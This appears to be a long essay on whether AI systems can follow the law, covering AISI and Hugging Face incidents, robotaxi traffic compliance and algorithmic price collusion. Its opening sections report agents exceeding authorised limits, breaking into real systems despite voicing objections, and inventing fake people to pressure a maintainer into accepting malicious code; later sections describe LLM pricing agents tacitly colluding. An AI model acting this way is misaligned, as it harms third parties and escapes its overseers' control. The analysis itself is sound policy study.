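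In a later AISI test, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one cyber challenge with seven models in July 2026. Agents took 19 such actions across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so the total of 19 overstates how many agents went wrong independently.

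In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it judged that several cases had come close to causing harm because only human vigilance had stopped the agent.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without exceeding its limits. But other agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how agents could use the internet. AISI is unsure when the agents understood that their targets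 were real.

A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, has behaved similarly in simulations. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, cites independent evaluations that OpenAI describes in Astra's system card, the document released with the model. In these evaluations, Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source projects.

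By contrast, Socket quotes OpenAI as finding that Sol exceeded its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. In the system card, OpenAI describes Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope.

Both sets of results could be correct, since the evaluators probably set different tasks. But if a model never attacks anything beyond its target in its developer's test and tries to in someone else's, it has at best learned to respect authorisation only in situations that resemble the developer's test.

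After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. AISI's percentages are therefore more informative about agents inside laboratories, which often run without those protections, and are not estimates of what a customer's agent would do.

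### What computer-crime law requires

Laws against breaking into computers are decades old. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and thereby obtain information. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to secure access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised. Australia's federal Criminal Code has a similar offence for restricted data. Some of the Hugging Face credentials that the agents used were publicly exposed, but this would not help a human defendant much, since finding a credential does not give anyone permission to use it.

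A person who had done what the agents did and written down the same thoughts would be in serious legal trouble. But these offences apply only to persons, and an AI agent is not one. OpenAI and Anthropic are legal persons, but neither meant its agents to break into anybody's systems. This leaves a gap, because only the company can be a defendant but it is the software that appears to have had the guilty mind.

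Prosecutors have a few ways of closing the gap, but none works well here. Courts treat someone who uses a child or a dupe to commit a crime as having committed it personally. That doctrine would cover a criminal who sent an agent to rob a bank's customers, but it applies only when there is a guilty person behind the act.

A prosecutor might instead point to what the company already knew. In late May, an internal OpenAI team had seen agents use the message board and reach the internet. When a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. This may look careless in hindsight, but being careless is not the same as intending to enter Hugging Face's servers. The US statute has an offence covering reckless damage, but it applies only if the defendant intentionally accessed the computer.

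Australian law goes somewhat further by allowing a court to attribute intention or knowledge to a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. The prosecutor would still have to show that an employee, agent or officer carried out the physical act, and a court might well decide that "agent" here does not include software. The law firm Sparke Helmore has examined how Australian criminal and privacy law may apply to such incidents. Privacy law depends less on intent, but its duty to keep data secure falls on whoever holds the data, who in an intrusion is the victim.

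The legal consequences have been modest so far. Both companies notified the organisations they could reach, and GitHub, which hosted the open-source project in AISI's test, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms of service. Neither company mentioned a criminal charge in its account of the incidents. Civil claims, which do not always require intent, may matter more than prosecutions.

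### Whether software can intend anything

If a legislature closed part of the gap by giving agents legal duties, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, a court would have to decide whether an agent had intended to break in. That would depend partly on what an intention is.

Realists hold that an intention is a real state inside the agent that represents an outcome and helps cause the action. On this view, an agent's written reasoning is only indirect evidence, so a realist court would want experts to examine the model's internal workings. In the Hugging Face case, this would have been difficult even with good tools, because OpenAI had quarantined the main model. Wijk and colleagues could not question it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either.

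Interpretivists hold that an agent has an intention if attributing one to it is the best way to explain and predict its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a well-known version of this view in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). An interpretivist court would find the Hugging Face case fairly easy. The agents pursued access for days, divided up the work and tried something else whenever one approach failed, which is hard to explain without supposing that they meant to get in. But a court using this method could attribute intentions too readily. People also predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to protect its queen, though few people would hold the program criminally responsible for its actions.

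The two views differ less over intent than one might expect, because most of the doubtful cases concern what the agent knew. Mythos 5 plainly meant to publish its package, but it had written that the registry was simulated. Under the UK statute, a person who honestly believed that would not be guilty of the basic offence, even if the belief was foolish, because they would not have known that the access was unauthorised. The model's conduct does not show whether it held this belief. It tried hard to open an account on the registry, including several failed attempts to get money for a phone number, and Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise. But an agent that sincerely believed in the simulation might have done the same.

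In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin avoid the question by arguing that the law should hold AI programs to objective standards of conduct and place responsibility on the people and companies that build and use them. This approach is sensible for compensation but suits serious crimes less well, because the requirement of a guilty mind keeps people from being imprisoned for accidents.

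### Failures of law and failures of compliance

Legislatures can help by writing a new rule if the intrusions happened because no rule covered them, but another rule will not add much if the agents broke a clear one.

The Hugging Face intrusion was a failure of compliance. The rule against unauthorised access was old and clear, and agents paraphrased it correctly before they broke it. The law later failed to hold anyone criminally responsible, but a clearer theory of criminal intent would not have stopped an agent already ignoring its own objections. The same applies to the Opus 4.7 runs and, if the report is accurate, to the Medicare portal.

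In AISI's July test, nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. AISI notes that such instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training. An agent that followed the law would have been most useful where these instructions were missing. A tester cannot list every forbidden act in advance, but the law already prohibits many of them, including most ways of secretly putting malicious code on other people's computers.

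The Mythos 5 package fits neither description well, because the model had a rule and misjudged the facts. An agent with fuller values might have done better, since someone who cares about strangers' computers would take precautions even without being certain that they are real. The law has a similar idea in recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. A developer could train an agent to treat every system as real unless it has strong evidence otherwise. That would be much less work than giving it complete values, though it would also make security tests less realistic.

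Additional values would probably not have helped in the other intrusions. Agents at Hugging Face already recognised that the attack was both unethical and unauthorised, but these objections rarely changed what they did. Agents that override their objections in this way would probably override those arising from additional values too.

A legal duty on developers would not have required the agents' cooperation. OpenAI had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but did not use it during these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. A law requiring such monitoring during dangerous tests could have prevented the intrusion if somebody had acted on the alert, but the staff on call in June had not acted on one.

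Many of the individual acts in the intrusion were wrongful in themselves, so it was not an aggregate harm like the clinics' antibiotic shortage. Obedience would have prevented it, but only if very nearly every agent had obeyed. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the great majority never attacked Hugging Face. One agent found the working credentials and posted them where the others could use them.

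## Robotaxis and traffic law

Driverless taxis are probably the clearest existing case of task-limited systems that have to obey a body of law. A robotaxi only needs to carry a passenger from one address to another, but dozens of traffic rules apply on the way. Traffic law is a harder test of what following the law means than laws against computer intrusion, because drivers have small reasons to break it all the time, while an honest agent rarely has a good reason to break intrusion laws.

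Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, the leading US operator, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that autumn.

### Open texture and incomplete contracts

No traffic code could settle in advance everything that happens in 100 million miles of driving. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates. General words have clear cases and doubtful ones, a feature of rules that Hart called open texture. Legislators cannot remove all the doubtful cases beforehand, because they cannot foresee every combination of facts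 and have not decided what they would want in situations they never imagined.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, made a similar point about AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not say what each party must do in every circumstance. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, but people can still work under them because courts and shared norms supply the missing terms. The paper compares the objective that designers give an AI system to such a contract. Suppose a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room, and somebody puts a vase in its path. A human worker would walk around the vase without being told to. The robot has only the written terms, so it may knock the vase over.

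Replacing the objective with a statute does not remove this problem, because people also rely on shared norms to fill gaps in statutes. A robotaxi given only the traffic code would have much the same problem as the robot with the boxes.

### A lorry beside a solid line

Suppose a town's traffic code forbids crossing a solid centre line, with no exceptions, and a lorry stops on a narrow street to unload for half an hour. A sensible driver would wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic and cross the line to pass the lorry, and almost nobody would object even though this is illegal.

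A robotaxi that obeys the code literally stays behind the lorry, so other drivers have to pass both vehicles. If passing the lorry alone takes 30 metres in the oncoming lane, a driver at 20 km/h spends about 5 seconds there. Each waiting taxi adds roughly 8 metres, so a queue of five raises the distance to 70 metres and the time to nearly 13 seconds. By obeying the law, the taxis have more than doubled other drivers' exposure to the head-on collisions that the line was supposed to prevent. Pricing algorithms show that gaps in a law can also permit harm.

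The town could write an exception like the one in Britain's Highway Code, which lets drivers cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. But "stationary" is open-textured too. A lorry at the back of a queue for a red light is stationary, so a taxi that applied the exception literally might drive up the wrong side of the road past the whole queue. The town could amend the rule again, but this would be slow, and the amendment would have its own doubtful cases.

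A robotaxi can decide whether to cross a line to pass a lorry without having complete human values, but it must take into account what the line is for, whether the road is clear and what other drivers would accept. One approach that Kolt and colleagues survey is to give AI systems a collection of earlier decisions to reason from by analogy, as judges do with precedents. They doubt that current systems can make complex normative judgments this way, but the decision to pass a lorry is relatively simple.

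### School buses

The law on stopped school buses leaves much less to interpret. All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, as CBS News noted in *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on while the arm was still out.

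Waymo explained the cause in a filing to the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users, it sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car past to get out of the way.

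A feature meant as a courtesy caused the violation. Waymo had given the software two reasonable considerations, staying still for the bus and clearing the way, and a bad prediction about what the bus driver wanted led it to favor the second. More values would not obviously have helped, because the software would have weighed them using the same bad prediction. A flat rule against moving while the stop arm is out would have worked better, since it does not depend on guessing what the driver wants. Waymo's remedy moves toward such a rule, as the new software no longer puts clearing the way ahead of staying still for the bus.

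The first known incident was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles to fix it between 5 and 17 November. It formally declared a recall in December. By then it knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 illegal passes by late January, including some after the recall. The district asked Waymo more than once to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school.

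One of the later cases had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. The software had stopped the car at the right moment and requested the fact it needed, but the worker's answer was wrong. Five other passenger vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

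The NTSB can only make recommendations, but NHTSA regulates the vehicles. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and on 9 November 2026 it began a further inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was in place. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

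### What the crash figures measure

Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. Even at only 2,000 a week, they would have met about 14,000 in the roughly seven weeks that produced the 12 citations, or fewer than one citation per 1,000 encounters. The true violation rate must be higher, because many buses have no camera, but it could still be lower than the human rate, as Waymo claims. Austin objected that even a small number of illegal passes puts children at risk.

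The illegal passes reported by January do not appear in crash statistics because they caused no collisions. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports, from the newspaper's analysis of federal data, that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles still tripled last year, as the company put more cars on the road. Both can be true because the crash rate falls when mileage grows faster than crashes. If crashes triple while mileage quadruples, for example, the rate falls by a quarter.

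A falling rate does not show that the cars are safer than people. To test that, Waymo's researchers have compared the fleet's crash rate with estimates for human drivers on similar roads, and they report far fewer injuries. People often don't report minor crashes, but Waymo has to, so researchers must adjust the human figures upwards. Comparisons of serious crashes need less adjustment, but such crashes are rare, so reliable figures require many more miles of driving.

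A collision in Santa Monica shows how much the assessment of a robotaxi can depend on the human driver it is compared with. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who had run into the road near her school from behind a double-parked car. She had minor injuries. Blad quotes the company as saying that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before contact, and that in its model an attentive human would have hit her at about 14. The model starts from the moment the child appeared, but a cautious driver might already have been going slower than 17 mph. NHTSA is also investigating how the cars should behave near schools at drop-off time.

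### Tickets for cars without drivers

Until recently, California police could do very little when a driverless car broke a traffic rule. The Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) describes a Waymo that made an illegal U-turn in front of officers in San Bruno. State law required them to issue moving violation tickets to a licensed person, and nobody was in the driver's seat.

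Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. The company must respond within 72 hours, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then reviews the incident. If the company can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, as Jacobs reports in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*.

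A ticket goes on one person's licence and is meant to make that person drive better, whereas the notice goes to the organisation that can change the software, and the possible penalty covers the whole fleet. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather as options short of a ban. The same rules let local emergency officials close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of the message, which is faster than any authority could clear human drivers from a street by sending one.

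### One driver in thousands of cars

Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, but an error in shared software is present in every car and appears wherever the conditions that trigger it occur. Waymo reported in its recall filing that all 3,067 of its vehicles had the school-bus defect. In one incident near Burlingame, three Waymo taxis drove into the same closed construction zone on a freeway.

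Cars that share software respond in the same way, so a cautious response can also cause a traffic jam. During the San Francisco power failure in December 2025, Waymo's cars froze at junctions where the traffic lights were out and blocked other vehicles (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). One car that stops because it cannot determine who has priority is a nuisance, but many stopping at once can obstruct a district, which comes close to aggregate harm. A rule about how each car should treat a dead traffic light might not be enough, and a limit on how many cars may operate during a power cut would address the problem more directly.

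Because robotaxis in a fleet share software, one correction reaches every car. Waymo updated its fleet's handling of school buses in 12 days, and no government could retrain 3,000 human drivers in that time. But an earlier update, released in August, had caused the fault. Updates spread new errors as quickly as corrections, so testing an update before release matters more than testing any individual driver.

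A correction also helps only if the engineers have found the right cause. The November update could not have prevented the Michigan worker's wrong answer. Waymo has struggled longer with construction zones. In June 2026, it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles and took corrective action after cars had driven into freeway construction zones, but there were more incidents in November. On 11 November, the DMV barred driverless Waymos from all California freeways until the company shows that it has fixed the problem (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo also suspended freeway service in other states.

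The DMV could impose the freeway ban without knowing what was wrong with the software or trusting it, but the ban also stops thousands of trips that would have been safe.

### Perfect enforcement

If engineers made every car follow every traffic rule, some of the rules would have different effects than they do now. O'Keefe and colleagues compare such automatic compliance to perfect enforcement, and cite research on what would happen if automated monitoring replaced selective enforcement of the EU's data protection law. Rules that authorities had seldom applied could start to restrict behavior, perhaps much more than the legislators had intended.

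Robotaxis could make a speed limit stricter without anyone voting to change it. Suppose a town sets a limit of 30 mph on a single-lane road where police ignore anyone driving below 35. The council may have chosen 30 because it expected people to drive at 35. If one car in ten is a robotaxi that never exceeds 30, the drivers behind each one have to slow down too, and on a busy road that soon means nearly everyone. The change may be an improvement, since slower cars kill fewer pedestrians, but the council never considered whether it was worth the longer journeys.

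O'Keefe and colleagues do not ask for perfect obedience to every law, so policymakers would have to decide how strictly AI systems must obey. In traffic law, the strictness should vary by rule. A robotaxi should almost always obey the rule against passing a stopped school bus, because waiting takes a minute and a mistake could kill a child. It should be allowed to cross a solid line when a lorry blocks its lane.

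Speed limits are more awkward because software needs an exact number, whereas a police officer can overlook 33 mph in a 30 mph zone without a written policy. A regulator who approves 33 for robotaxis has in effect raised their limit. Changing the sign would be more honest, but human drivers might then do 40. Towns may eventually need separate limits for human drivers, who treat them as approximate, and robotaxis, which follow them exactly.

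Robotaxi companies should not decide alone which traffic rules their cars may break, because they earn more from faster trips. A company that programs its cars to cross solid lines also makes that choice for every car it operates, while a human driver makes it for one street. California already requires companies to prepare a structured safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe, before they apply to deploy commercially. The state could require the safety case to list which traffic rules the software may break and when.

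## Pricing algorithms and antitrust law

A shop that buys a lamp for $10 and sells it for $16 has done nothing illegal, and neither has the shop next door if it also charges $16, even though their customers may be paying far more than they would under competition. Whether anyone has broken the law depends mainly on how the two prices came to match. Software can now make them match without anyone having arranged it. This is the best-documented case of aggregate harm from systems that may each be lawful.

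Ride-sharing apps, airlines and Amazon all use algorithms to set prices. In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), Alexander MacKay and Samuel Weinstein note that prices in many markets did not fall to competitive levels, even though such software at first seemed likely to create near-perfect competition because it can respond immediately to a rival's price cut.

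### Why an agreement matters

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, dates from 1890 and prohibits any "contract, combination or conspiracy" that unreasonably restrains trade. In July 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained how this applies to software in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc*, a case about casino hotels. All three words require some form of agreement. Plaintiffs seldom have direct proof of one, so they may rely on circumstantial evidence, but matching prices are not enough without "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire or conduct that would be irrational for a firm in a competitive market. An agreement between competitors on prices is illegal in itself, so plaintiffs who prove one don't have to show that it did harm.

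EU law is slightly broader because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers both agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without reaching a formal agreement. Each firm must decide independently what to do, but it may watch its rivals and adapt to them.

Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can keep prices high without an agreement. Each owner can read the other's sign and knows that the other would match a price cut within the hour, so neither cuts, and both earn more than they would under competition. Economists call this tacit collusion. Lawmakers did not forbid it because a court would have to order an owner to ignore the sign across the road, or to cut prices when doing so would only lose money.

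The gap mattered less when people set all the prices. Tacit collusion is difficult with more than a few sellers, because each has to guess why the others changed their prices. The Third Circuit observed that software can remove much of this difficulty by monitoring rivals in real time.

### Agreements that software carries out

The law is easiest to apply when people make an agreement and use software to carry it out. Two companies selling celebrity posters on Amazon's UK site agreed not to undercut each other, then set their repricing software to undercut everyone else. An article on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' commentary, quotes emails that employees sent when the software failed. In one, an employee complained that the other company's program must be broken. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in 2016 that the companies had broken competition law.

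The software did not affect their liability. It may have made the agreement more effective, since a human employee would eventually have forgotten to exempt the other seller.

### One pricing tool for many rivals

What counts as an agreement is less obvious when competitors never speak to each other but all buy the same pricing software. Lawyers compare this arrangement to a wheel, with the software company as the hub and its customers as the spokes. The competitors break the law only if they have an agreement among themselves, which is the rim connecting the spokes.

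The guests who sued the Atlantic City casino hotels allege that each hotel continuously sent its private room prices and occupancy to a program called Rainmaker, which used data from all the hotels to recommend prices to each one. The hotels allegedly accepted 90% of the recommendations. Between 2017 and 2019, their occupancy fell by 8% while room revenue rose by about 22%. Letting occupancy fall is odd for a casino hotel, because fewer guests also means fewer gamblers.

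A lower court had dismissed the case for lack of an agreement among the hotels themselves. The Third Circuit reversed, reasoning that each hotel allegedly knew the others were also contributing private data and following the recommendations. It decided only that the allegations were plausible, and the guests still have to prove them.

Less than a year earlier, another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had upheld the dismissal of a similar complaint about Las Vegas hotels (Arnold & Porter, *Leaving Las Vegas*, 2026). Holland & Knight (2026) see an emerging consensus in such results that claims can survive if the plaintiffs allege that the software pooled competitors' private information, and tend to be dismissed otherwise.

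The Third Circuit borrowed a test from a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission. If it would be illegal for a man named Bob to collect confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and tell them all what to charge, it is probably illegal for an algorithm to do the same. The test works well when firms share pricing software. But if each hotel uses its own algorithm, which reads only public prices and has no contact with the others, and all the algorithms learn that cutting prices backfires, guests pay more even though nobody has broken the law.

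European courts can deal with a shared tool in a comparable way. Eturas, a Lithuanian travel booking platform, messaged travel agents about a cap on discounts and applied it through its software. In 2016 the European Court of Justice ruled that agents who knew of the cap could be liable if they failed to distance themselves from it. That approach cannot be used against firms whose separate algorithms have learned not to compete, because the firms have no common scheme to know about or object to.

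### How reward and retaliation keep prices high

Suppose the two lamp shops, Smith's and Jones's, share 100 customers a day. The customers will pay up to $16, buy from whichever shop is cheaper, and divide evenly if the prices are equal. Prices are in whole dollars, and each lamp still costs the shop $10. At $16, each shop sells 50 lamps and earns $300. If only Smith cuts his price to $15, he sells all 100 and earns $500 that day. Jones has the same incentive, so one would expect them to undercut each other until the price is about $11 and each earns $50.

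Retaliation can make a price cut unprofitable. If Jones responds to any cut by charging $11 for a day, and Smith matches that price before both return to $16, Smith gains $200 on the day of the cut and loses $250 the next day. The cut is profitable only if Smith values a dollar tomorrow at less than 80 cents today.

A learning algorithm can find this out by trial and error. In one common method, Q-learning, the algorithm keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, p) of the long-run profit from charging price p in situation s, where the situation is usually the prices both shops charged last time. After each round it replaces the old estimate with

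(1 − α) × Q(s, p) + α × [profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the new situation].

α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ is the weight on the future. At first the algorithm often tries prices at random. If a cut to $15 brings in $500 but leads to a situation where every price earns little, the second term in the brackets falls, and the estimate for cutting drops below the estimate for staying at $16. Each shop's programmer gave the software only the goal of making more money, and nothing in the formula refers to the rival's profit or to an agreement.

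### Evidence from simulations and petrol stations

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues put two Q-learning sellers in a simulated market. Each seller had 15 prices to choose from and a memory of only the previous round, and the two could not communicate. Their profits typically ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

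The high prices could have resulted from the algorithms failing to learn how to compete, so the researchers tested this by forcing one seller to cut its price once. The other seller retaliated in the next round, and then both prices gradually returned to roughly their old level. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* describes the learned punishment as a disproportionately large price drop. This is good evidence that the threat of a price war was keeping prices high.

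The experiments are weaker evidence about real shops. The algorithms typically needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take 97 years at one price change an hour. A company could train its software in a simulation first, but the simulation would have to resemble its market fairly closely. In the experiments, demand was mostly stable and the sellers were usually identical. Adding sellers also reduced the average gain, from 85% with two sellers to 56% with four.

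The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In a 2020 version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues had no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its price and how quickly it responded to rivals. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins, so the researchers estimated the software's effect using how widely each station's brand had adopted it elsewhere.

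Margins rose by 9% on average at stations that adopted the software and had local competitors, and did not change at adopting stations without any. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. The increase started about a year after the second station adopted it, which is roughly what one would expect if the algorithms had needed time to learn.

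A 28% rise in margins can mean a small rise in price. A station that had been making 8 cents on a litre would charge drivers about 2 cents more. The study also could not establish which program each station used. Two stations with the same supplier might be in the same legal position as the casino hotels, while two with separate programs would be colluding tacitly, which the law permits. The margins look the same either way, so a regulator could not tell from them whether there was a case to bring.

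### Language models as sellers

Language models do not need the 97 years of practice that earlier pricing algorithms did. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that the practical barriers to collusion included this long training and the risk that a competitor would exploit the algorithms. Researchers therefore wanted to know whether models without these barriers would also keep prices high.

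In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds in a simulated market. Each agent saw past prices and profits and could leave notes for its later self. The researchers told the agents to pursue long-run profit and did not mention collusion, yet prices settled above the competitive level.

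The wording of the instructions affected the agents' prices. Agents reminded that undercutting a competitor usually sells more of the product set lower prices, though still above the competitive level. Agents given the other version wrote more often about avoiding a price war. A business owner could choose between two such prompts without realising that the choice affected competition, and it would be hard to call either prompt an agreement with anyone.

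Most of this research uses identical or nearly identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) examines whether collusion survives when competitors differ as much as real companies do, and finds that it is fragile. The study tests agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, in a repeated pricing game. It starts from a standard theorem that sellers can sustain tacit collusion only if they care enough about the future. In the lamp example, if Smith values tomorrow's dollar at 70 cents, Smith counts the punishment as a loss of only $175 and takes the $200. One impatient seller is therefore enough to start a price war.

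Differences between sellers may therefore protect customers better than the law does. This protection is weakest when competitors buy similar agents with similar default settings, which is cheap and natural for small businesses.

Customers' own AI agents may create a further problem. Pierucci and colleagues describe work by Affonso (2026) on platforms and sellers that independently learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants. A platform can learn to display products in a way that misleads the assistants, while a seller learns to price accordingly. The platform and the seller have made no agreement and are not even competitors.

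### High prices without threats

Work by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, which Quanta reported in October 2025, shows that prices can rise even when algorithms do not retaliate. Regulators who look only for retaliation would therefore miss part of the problem.

Their result concerns algorithms that guarantee a seller will have no "swap regret", a type with a good reputation. A seller has no swap regret if, after many rounds, there is no price it charged that it could have replaced every time with some other price and earned more. Jason Hartline of Northwestern University and two graduate students showed in 2024 that when all sellers use such algorithms, prices end up competitive.

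Now suppose only Jones uses such an algorithm. Smith ignores Jones and picks a price at random, charging $16 on 70 days out of 100 and $14 on the other 30. Jones's algorithm learns that $15 is the best reply. At that price, Jones sells to everyone on the 70 days when Smith charges $16, earning $35,000, whereas $14 would bring in $34,000 and $13 only $30,000. Smith sells to everyone on the 30 days when he charges $14, earning $12,000, more than double the $5,000 he would make at $11. Customers pay $14 or $15, even though neither seller has threatened the other.

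Profits in this version are lopsided, and Smith might eventually want some of Jones's. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues found combinations of algorithms in which neither seller gains by switching to another algorithm and prices are close to what a monopolist would charge. According to Quanta, the two sellers earn nearly the same in these combinations. The researchers suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may have to expand to include strategies that contain no threats.

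Differences in repricing speed can also raise prices. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay model firms that reprice at different intervals. A slower firm has little reason to cut its price if it expects a faster rival to undercut it immediately. The faster firm charges lower prices and earns higher profits, and each firm gains from choosing a different speed from its rivals.

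Hartline does not regard Smith's strategy as collusion, since collusion requires at least two parties and Smith acts alone. He may be right about the definition, but customers still pay $15, and a statute limited to collusion would not help them.

### The RealPage judgment

The largest US case so far concerns shared software. In August 2024 the Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, which sells the country's leading rent-setting programs, alleging that it used landlords' private data to recommend rents to their competitors. The programs also had "guardrails", rules that overrode the model and, according to the complaint, tended to push rents up.

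The parties proposed a settlement in November 2025. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) distinguishes between running the software and training it. When the software recommends a rent, it may generally use only public data and the landlord's own private data. When RealPage trains its models, it may use other landlords' private data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from a lease still in force. Existing models may not learn about any area smaller than a state, and future ones may not learn about any area smaller than the country.

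The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) also restricts the software's influence on landlords. RealPage may not discourage them from rejecting a recommendation. Any limit on daily price changes must be the same for increases and decreases, and each landlord chooses the percentage. A monitor will check compliance for three years, which may be extended by up to 18 months.

The settlement contains no fine and no finding of wrongdoing, as Baker McKenzie's *United States DOJ settles RealPage case* (2025) notes. Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* quotes a critic who thinks it gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing. The government was still defending the terms in May 2026, according to Perlman's *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (2026), but RealPage had agreed to follow them while the court considered them.

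The criticism is too harsh about private data, because a landlord can no longer get a recommendation based on what the building across the street charged its last ten tenants. But advertised rents are public, and the software may still use them. Calvano's simulated sellers learned to retaliate using only past prices, without knowing anything about a rival's costs, sales or plans. The judgment therefore removes what made RealPage's arrangement look like a conspiracy, but still lets the software use the only information about rivals that those sellers needed.

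Advertised rents are probably a less accurate basis for retaliation than the private records, because they omit individual discounts and change for many reasons. This is a fairly good argument for the data limits, though it holds only if landlords keep their discounts private.

### Criminal warnings and civil settlements

In May 2026 Daniel Glad, the Justice Department's acting head of criminal antitrust enforcement, said the department was open to bringing criminal cases, as well as civil suits, where competitors used the same tool on the understanding that it would use their private data to set each other's prices (Sheppard Mullin's *Collusion By Code* (2026)). Individuals who fix prices can go to prison for up to ten years.

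Glad was more cautious in September. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), he noted that the casino ruling came at an early stage of a civil case, while a criminal prosecutor must prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt. He advised companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go. A company could follow that advice and still keep its prices high if its pricing agent had learned to use public prices to retaliate against competitors' price cuts.

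Landlords have mostly settled. In October 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee approved payments of nearly $360 million to renters, as Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The money comes from 41 companies, which deny wrongdoing. The case against RealPage itself continues, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*.

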